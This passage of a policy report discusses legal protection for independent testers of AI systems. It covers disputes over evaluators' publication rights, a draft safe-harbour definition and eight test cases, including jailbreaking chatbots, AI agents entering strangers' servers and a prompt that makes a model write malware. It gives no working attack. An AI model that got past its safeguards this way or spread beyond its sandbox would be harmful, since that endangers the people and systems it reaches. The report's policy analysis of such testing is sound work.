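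### The dispute over publication

On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. A month earlier Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence".

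The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second restriction is reasonable for individuals but would be damaging if it applied to whole organisations. METR did work at both Anthropic and OpenAI that August, and few other groups could have replaced it at either.

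Another person told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Three weeks later, METR's second study of Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), provided an example. It estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material was confidential and might help competitors move faster.

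That explanation is plausible, since a rival would want to know how Anthropic had sped up its research. The redactions also did not stop METR from disagreeing with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

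Readers still have to take much of this on trust. METR could say that Anthropic had removed information and whether its own findings depended on it, which is better than a silent omission. But METR admits that the hidden evidence often had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot check which is best. A government body or a second evaluator, bound by the same duty of confidentiality, could read the full version and say publicly whether the evidence supported the conclusions. This would keep the information confidential without leaving the judgement to one organisation.

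### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

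The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell whose account is right, because it is not publicly clear what Korbak told METR or whether he had permission to share it. OpenAI has a fair general point that it cannot let every employee decide alone which secrets to share outside the company. But staff who see colleagues lose their jobs after a dispute like this may become more guarded with evaluators, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

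A safe harbour for outsiders would not have protected any of the three, because they were employees. Charnock and colleagues expect that staff may tell on-site evaluators things they have not raised with management, but that some may also censor themselves or move sensitive discussions elsewhere. An assessment contract should therefore say which subjects employees may discuss and through which channels, and the developer should promise not to punish anyone who follows those rules. Employees could then check the rules before speaking, and the developer could still act against someone who disclosed unrelated secrets.

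### For and against a graded rule

A graded rule is one way to settle the disagreement. Anyone who tested a public product in good faith would get basic protection from lawsuits and account closures. People who wanted deeper access would have to pass stricter vetting and accept stricter duties.

The best argument for this rule is that trusting the wrong person does more harm the more access that person has. A dishonest person with an ordinary account can do little that other customers can't, but one with a model stripped of its safeguards might use it to plan an attack. The EU's rules for social media data already make a similar distinction between public and internal data. A graded rule would also let legislators protect ordinary testers now, without waiting for a system to license evaluators.

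Critics can reply that this arrangement would give deep access to a few organisations that need developers' goodwill, and keep the most independent people away from the most important evidence. A journalist who suspected that a developer was giving testers specially chosen answers would have immunity but, on Goyal and colleagues' figures, could do no better than guess from the answers alone. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluation on the developer's terms serves a narrow, developer-centred purpose, and they want evaluators to examine everyday uses as well as catastrophic risks. A team embedded at the developer might not study how one business uses the model to draft emails or how another uses it to reject job applicants.

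Vetting for deeper access could also become a condition of basic protection. Once an approved group existed, a developer could argue that serious researchers should join it and that everyone else was just breaking the rules. The law would have to state that basic protection never depends on approval. It should also keep the penalties separate, so that an evaluator who broke a rule about laptops or notes could lose her deeper access but not the protection that every customer has.

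Neither side's argument settles whether developers should be required to grant deeper access. Some other industries are required to admit inspectors. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate without a federal inspector present. Charnock and colleagues point out that voluntary assessments can expose well-intentioned companies to legal and reputational risks that other companies avoid by refusing to take part. A legal duty to grant access would remove this advantage of refusing.

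On the other hand, inspectors in those industries have established rules to check against, whereas AI evaluators are still working out what to measure. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to get useful results from the access that companies have promised. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, and requiring every developer to admit them at once might spread them too thinly to find much. Developers would probably fight compulsory access much harder than a ban on suing testers, so a bill that combined the two could fail and leave ordinary testers without protection.

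It would be safer to pass basic protection on its own and introduce compulsory access gradually, starting with the most capable models and with questions that outsiders cannot answer from a public account. A public body should approve the evaluators, because a developer that could choose them would still control much of what they found. Approved evaluators could also follow up leads from ordinary testers. If the tester with 500 refusals could not tell whether the model contained the information needed to make the toxin, she could pass the question to a team with access to a version without refusals, and the team could publish the answer without giving her that version.

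## A definition written out and tried on eight cases

A law that gave basic protection to everyone who tests a public AI product would need wording that a court could apply. The wording below is this report's own draft, and no legislature or company has proposed it. It leaves out definitions and cross-references that a real bill would need.

In 2024 Senator Mark Warner urged the Copyright Office to make sure that any exemption for AI research included clear signs of good faith, according to *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), a memo from the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers, who supported the exemption. The draft never uses the words "good faith", but it tries to supply those signs by listing what a tester must and must not do, so that she can check most of these conditions before she starts.

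### The text and where it comes from

> **1. Purpose.** Independent AI safety research means testing an AI system, including its safeguards, to learn whether it behaves in a harmful, unsafe or unlawful way. Testing by the developer's employees, contractors or agents does not count. The tester does not need formal qualifications, an institutional affiliation or an advance plan.

The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers wanted to protect testing for "bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs", and clause 1 covers the same testing in more general words. Clause 1 includes Reid Southen's film stills and a study of a biased hiring model. The Justice Department's definition leaves out both because neither involves a security flaw. The department's computer crime section told the Copyright Office that the existing exemption for security research might be too narrow for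 such work.

The U.S. Copyright Office objected that the council's wording would cover programs outside the AI system. Clause 1 is narrower, so nobody could use an AI feature in a television as an excuse for unlocking films. It also stops developers from claiming the protection for their own staff. In clause 5, the draft bans the worst motives by name instead of requiring, as the council and the Justice Department do, that the tester act "solely" for research.

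> **2. Care.** The tester must take reasonable precautions against harming others or disrupting a service they use, judged by what people knew when the test began. Damage to the developer's reputation does not count as harm. If the AI system can act on other computers, the tester must block the connections the system does not need, check that the block works, watch the test and be able to stop it.

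Clause 2 concerns the tester's planning, as the Justice Department's definition does, but requires reasonable precautions instead of the avoidance of "any harm". The rules on connections respond to the break-ins of 2026. Without them, someone could release an AI agent onto the internet and call the damage a research accident. The last sentence prevents a developer from treating bad publicity as harm, which IBM's policy arguably allows.

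> **3. Data.** The tester may take only as much of other people's data as she needs to show that a flaw exists. She must then stop, tell the developer promptly, keep the data secure, and delete it when the developer confirms the flaw or after 90 days. The same rules apply to answers about any subject on an official list of dangerous subjects. If output is illegal to possess, she must report it and delete it at once.

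The limit on what the researcher may take resembles the one in Anthropic's disclosure policy, and the duties to stop, report and delete come from Longpre and colleagues. Together, these conditions exclude a thief who downloads a whole customer database and says he was demonstrating a leak.

In May 2026, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported that Britain's planned defence to the Computer Misuse Act would require researchers to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, before they could confirm that it was real. Security professionals objected that such a report would be nearly worthless, because system owners routinely want proof before they act. Clause 3 therefore lets the tester collect enough evidence to prove her finding.

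> **4. Disclosure.** The tester must promptly report any flaw that could help someone cause serious injury or break into a computer. She must withhold the details until the developer fixes the flaw or 90 days have passed since her report, whichever comes first. She must report any other finding no later than the day she publishes it or files it in court. She must never publish answers on the official list of dangerous subjects. Otherwise she may publish when she likes, whether or not the developer agrees.

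The definition applies Longpre and colleagues' usual 90-day wait only to findings that an attacker could use. Without the wait, someone could post a working attack and claim to be a researcher. But if the wait covered every finding, a developer could delay an embarrassing result about bias by calling it a vulnerability. Withholding details is practical because researchers already do it. In the jailbreak studies that the U.S. Copyright Office reviewed in 2024, they left out the model's answers, shortened them or printed only a few examples.

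> **5. Use of the findings.** The tester must not demand anything in return for silence, sell a flaw to someone likely to exploit it, sell the AI system's output as training data, or use that output to build a competing model. A model she builds only to study safety and does not sell or release is not a competing model. She may accept pay or a reward for testing. She may use her findings in a legal claim if she keeps a record of every attempt.

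The ban on extortion follows the Justice Department's example of bad faith. The rest is more specific than Portugal's rule, which Infosecurity Magazine describes as a ban on acting for "economic advantage". Naming the forbidden uses excludes copiers and blackmailers but not people who test for a living.

> **6. Exclusions.** This section does not protect a tester who deliberately (a) enters a computer system or another person's account without the owner's permission, except by using the AI system under test through her own account, or (b) makes sexual images of children without a permit from a public authority.

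Exclusion (a) is adapted from Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack, which depends on whether the access was authorised. It also matches federal charging policy. The Department of Justice says that creating fictional accounts on a hiring or housing website is not enough for criminal charges, but it may still charge a user who knowingly accesses other users' emails. Without this exclusion, an intruder could break into any company that used AI and claim protection by saying they were testing it.

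Exclusion (b) follows the British permit scheme and prevents offenders from using research as an excuse. Longpre and colleagues also recommended that governments provide guidelines and, where appropriate, safe harbours for such tests. The word "deliberately" protects someone who gets an illegal image from a harmless prompt, if she reports and deletes it.

> **7. Proof.** A tester who claims protection must first produce the records she has and say what she was looking for. If her account is credible, the other side must prove that she broke a condition. The developer may not decide the matter alone.

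The Knight First Amendment Institute's bill would leave the whole burden on the researcher, while some developers reserve the decision for themselves. Clause 7 avoids both problems. Neither an attacker's claim to be a researcher nor a developer's doubts about a researcher would settle a case alone. The clause's last sentence comes from Longpre and colleagues, and HackerOne gives its customers similar guidance.

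> **8. Protection.** If the tester meets the conditions above, the following rules apply.
> (a) The developer may not sue her or threaten to, and no court or arbitrator may treat her test of the AI system as a breach of contract, unauthorised access or circumvention of a copyright lock.
> (b) She commits no offence if the AI system enters another computer despite her precautions, as long as she stops it when she notices and tells the computer's owner immediately.
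> (c) The developer may suspend her account but must restore it within 30 days unless an independent reviewer upholds the suspension. She may not open another account in the meantime.
> (d) Anyone other than the developer may still sue over harm the test caused them.
> (e) She must keep any promise of confidentiality she made in return for access that ordinary customers do not have.

A definition protects nobody unless the law attaches consequences to it. Disclose.io makes this point about Connecticut's definition in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*.

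Clause 8 therefore covers several laws. The Hacking Policy Council's text states that meeting its conditions is no defence under other laws, and Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that the Justice Department's promise does not affect civil claims.

### The eight cases

The table's good-faith column follows Longpre and colleagues' proposal. The permission column is based on a hypothetical developer that runs a bug bounty for security flaws but has not authorised outsiders to jailbreak its models. This assumption is reasonable because Stanford HAI found in 2025 that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. The vetting column is based on rules like those in the EU and Britain, and the next column is based on current American law.

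| Case | Good faith, judged afterwards | Developer's permission | Vetted testers only | No broad safe harbour | The draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student jailbreaks a public chatbot and reports the flaw | Yes | No | No, unless approved first | No, though some claims against her look weak | Yes |
| Artist publishes at once | Doubtful | No | No | No | Yes, if he tells the developer that day |
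| Start-up enters a developer's business systems | Only within the developer's rules | Only within the developer's rules | Probably not | Only with permission | No |
| Rival copies outputs | No | No | No | No | No |
| Newspaper gathers evidence for a lawsuit | Doubtful | No | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Charity tests an image model for illegal images | Not from prosecution | Not from prosecution | Yes, with a permit | No | Only with a permit |
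| Evaluator publishes over the developer's objection | Yes, after the agreed wait | Depends on her contract | Yes, if approved | No | Yes, unless she promised confidentiality |
| Tester's AI agent enters a stranger's server | Not from the stranger or a prosecutor | Not from the stranger or a prosecutor | Unclear | No, though she may lack criminal intent | Yes from prosecution, if she took precautions; no from the stranger's claim |

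**The student** is the easiest case to defend, yet only the good-faith approach and the draft protect her. Permission would protect her if the developer had adopted HackerOne's text for AI research. Under vetting she would need approval before she typed the prompt, and strict criteria could make that impossible. According to The Record, the British plan would cover only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council. About 300 people hold that accreditation, or 0.4 per cent of the country's security workforce. Without protection, the student would have broken her contract, though critics of a broad safe harbour can argue that she has little to fear from copyright law, a view that the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* largely supports.

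Under Longpre and colleagues' proposal, the artist has to delay publishing if a court treats his pictures as a vulnerability that should be kept confidential. Under the draft, he can publish immediately because a picture of Darth Vader does not help anyone cause serious injury. A film studio could still sue him under clause 8(d). If the developer suspended him, he would also have to wait for the reviewer, whereas Southen kept opening new accounts.

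Clause 1 excludes the start-up because meeting transcripts and salary records are not part of an AI system, and using AI agents to get in doesn't change that. If the start-up stayed within the developer's bug-bounty rules, as Cathedral says it did at Anthropic, those rules would protect it even without the draft.

Under the good-faith approach, the word "primarily" could exclude the newspaper, because the newspaper also wanted damages. The draft omits that word and counts the legal complaint as a report to the developer, but it requires the newspaper to keep a record of every attempt.

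**The charity's** case shows the limits of any general definition. A developer cannot give permission for a crime, and a court that accepted the charity's good motives might still have to convict. The draft would help only after a government had created a permit scheme and issued permits, so in the United States it would not help until Congress acted.

The positions differ most on the evaluator. Anthropic's disclosure terms, quoted by CyberScoop, "fully support researchers' right to publicly disclose vulnerabilities", but Anthropic also asks researchers to coordinate the timing, which gives a developer some power to delay disclosure. Longpre and colleagues normally limit the delay to 90 days and the EU's code of practice to 30 business days, while the draft allows none for findings that attackers cannot use. An evaluator who learned something while working inside the company is in a different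 position, because she usually promised confidentiality to get that access.

In the last case, the server's owner never agreed to anything. The British plan would require accredited researchers to carry out tests personally, and the government has not said whether an AI agent's work would count. The draft excuses the tester's crime but still lets the owner sue her, though the owner may have to prove negligence.

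### Changing one fact

Suppose the artist discovers a prompt that makes the model write working malware, and posts the prompt at once. His profession, account and wish to warn the public are the same as before, but he loses protection under clause 4 because an attacker could use the prompt that day. His lack of credentials is irrelevant. He would have kept his protection if he had posted only that the flaw existed and sent the prompt to the developer.

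The outcome in the rival's case depends on what happens to the copy. A university laboratory might send the same questions, collect the same answers and train the same model to find out whether dangerous abilities survive copying. If it kept the model on its own computers and published only the results, Clause 5 would protect it, even though its traffic might look identical to the rival's. The developer could still suspend the laboratory's accounts while a reviewer checked its explanation.

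### Who ends up on the wrong side

The student, the artist, the newspaper, the charity, the evaluator and the careful tester of an AI agent all have a good claim to some protection. Longpre and colleagues' proposal clearly covers the student and, after a wait, the evaluator. Vetting covers the charity and perhaps the evaluator. Neither permission nor existing law reliably covers any of the six. All four approaches exclude the rival, so their errors in these cases are all exclusions of people who deserve protection. But the rival is the only obvious pretender among the eight, so the cases are a poor test of how many pretenders each approach would admit.

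The draft also fails to protect some people it should. An artist who has never heard of the law may post his pictures without telling the developer, and would lose protection as a result. A security researcher who exposes a real weakness in a developer's business systems gets no protection if the developer has no bounty programme, however careful she was. Under clause 8(c), an honest tester could lose access for a month. Employees who reveal dangers inside a developer fall outside clause 1 and would need a whistleblower law.

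The worst person the definition might protect is an attacker who finds six jailbreaks, reports one and keeps five. He has broken clause 4, but to prove it the developer would have to find the other five in its logs and show that he knew they were jailbreaks. A company could also have its staff jailbreak a competitor's chatbot and use the results in an advertisement, because clause 5 forbids building a competing model but not publicising a competitor's flaws. That may be tolerable if the results are true. It is harder to accept that a tester could publish a method after 90 days even if it still unlocked dangerous answers. Without a time limit, though, a developer could prevent her from ever publishing by never fixing the flaw.

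### What each side would amend

Supporters of a good-faith test would probably count a public post that named the developer as a report, which would protect the uninformed artist. This change has almost no downside as long as it applies only to findings that attackers cannot use. Supporters might also extend clause 1 to ordinary security research, but that would cover break-ins to business systems, where other people's data is at much greater risk.

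Developers would want to add themselves to the people the tester must not harm, as IBM did, and to require notice before any publication. Both changes would weaken the draft, because a developer could use them against accurate criticism. They would have a better case for letting the independent reviewer extend the 90-day wait when a flaw still gives access to answers about the listed dangerous subjects. That would close the gap on the ninety-first day without leaving the decision to the developer.

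Supporters of vetting would replace the last sentence of clause 1 with a list of approved testers. Jen Ellis, who advises the British government on cyber policy, told The Record that tying a defence to professional roles or certificates would "criminalise the individual, not the act". A narrower amendment could require people to register before they give an AI agent hacking tools. This would not affect the student or the artist.

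Critics of any broad safe harbour would delete the part of clause 8 that overrides contracts, which would remove most of the protection. They would have a stronger argument for adding a sentence stating that conduct outside the definition is not unlawful for that reason alone. That addition would improve the draft by addressing their worry that an exemption for researchers casts doubt on whether what ordinary customers do is lawful.
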